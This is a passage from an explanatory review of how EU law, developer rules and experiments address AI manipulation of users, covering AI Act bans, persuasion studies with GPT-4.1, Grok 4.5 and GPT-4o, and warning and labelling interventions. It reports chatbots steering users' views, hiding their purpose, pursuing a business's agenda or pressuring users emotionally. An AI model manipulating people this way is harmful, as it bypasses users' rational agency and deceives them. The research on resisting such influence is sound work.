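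The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The provision covers a system's effects as well as its objective, despite using the word "purposefully". This approach to intent is broader than Noggle's or that of Susser and colleagues.

Both provisions remain in force with the same wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The regulation added two bans to Article 5, one on AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material.

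The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* date from February 2025, before the amendment. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes them as non-binding. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions if it is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. An appropriate appeal to fear could therefore be lawful, but the exception for lawful persuasion would be harder to apply to a chatbot that hid its purpose.

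Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four main risks in their most capable models. The code mainly covers influence on large populations or important decision-makers, so a single user's quarrel with a companion chatbot would normally fall outside it. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the AI Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In their experiments, they also count smaller harms, partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious ones and partly because small harms to many people can add up.

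### Developers' own rules

Some developers' rules deal more directly with how a model influences people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, much as Noggle's account would. It also treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is closer to the concern about hidden influence.

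2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited its models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. That rule leaves open what a model should do when a business supplies the agenda. In Jiang and colleagues' customer-service tests, OpenAI's models differed widely in how often they pursued the business's goal, so a developer's general rules are a poor guide to how any one model will behave.

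### Warnings before a conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested whether a short warning helps users resist AI persuasion. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans each had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see a warning that language models can sound convincing while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

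In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced its influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced its influence by 3.2 points, though this result was borderline statistically significant.

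Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot was told to argue for. The reduction for them was 3.5 points, so revealing the motive added no detectable benefit, though the experiment could have missed a modest one. Disclosing the bank's interest also made no difference in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). This figure averages the percentage reductions for different topics, tactics and warnings. In points, the average reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. These averages weight the results differently, so a quarter isn't exact either, but the true reduction is less certain than the 48 per cent estimate suggests.

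Both fractions might also be too low. The chatbots argued against people's starting views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale, so some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent. This drift can't explain the difference between people who saw the warning and those who didn't, because the warning was assigned at random.

Overall trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would also make people ignore accurate, balanced advice. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to resist manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

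The first experiment tested emotional appeals, and the researchers found no sign that the warning's effect varied with the topic or tactic. But only two of the 32 estimates in that check compared facts with emotion, so it could easily have missed a difference. Neither experiment tested jokes or social pressure. A warning that a chatbot may present one-sided information might help less when the chatbot makes a user feel guilty for leaving, because the user has few facts to question.

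### Labels on messages

Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't tell people that it may be one-sided. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

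The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so a large effect is unlikely. About 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed that an AI was the author, so most had not missed it. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

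Participants read messages and could not reply, which matters because Tomaino found that a supposed AI was more persuasive than a supposed human only when people could reply. The experiment also took place in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI. But its results support the view that knowing a machine wrote something is different from knowing that somebody is using the machine to persuade you.

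Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsement, which readers may find convincing whoever the author is. They didn't test emotional appeals or pressure to conform, but they suggest that labelling a message as AI-written might matter more when the message sounds personal and human. For example, a parent's story about a frightening morning at the school gate could become much less persuasive once readers learn that no parent wrote it.
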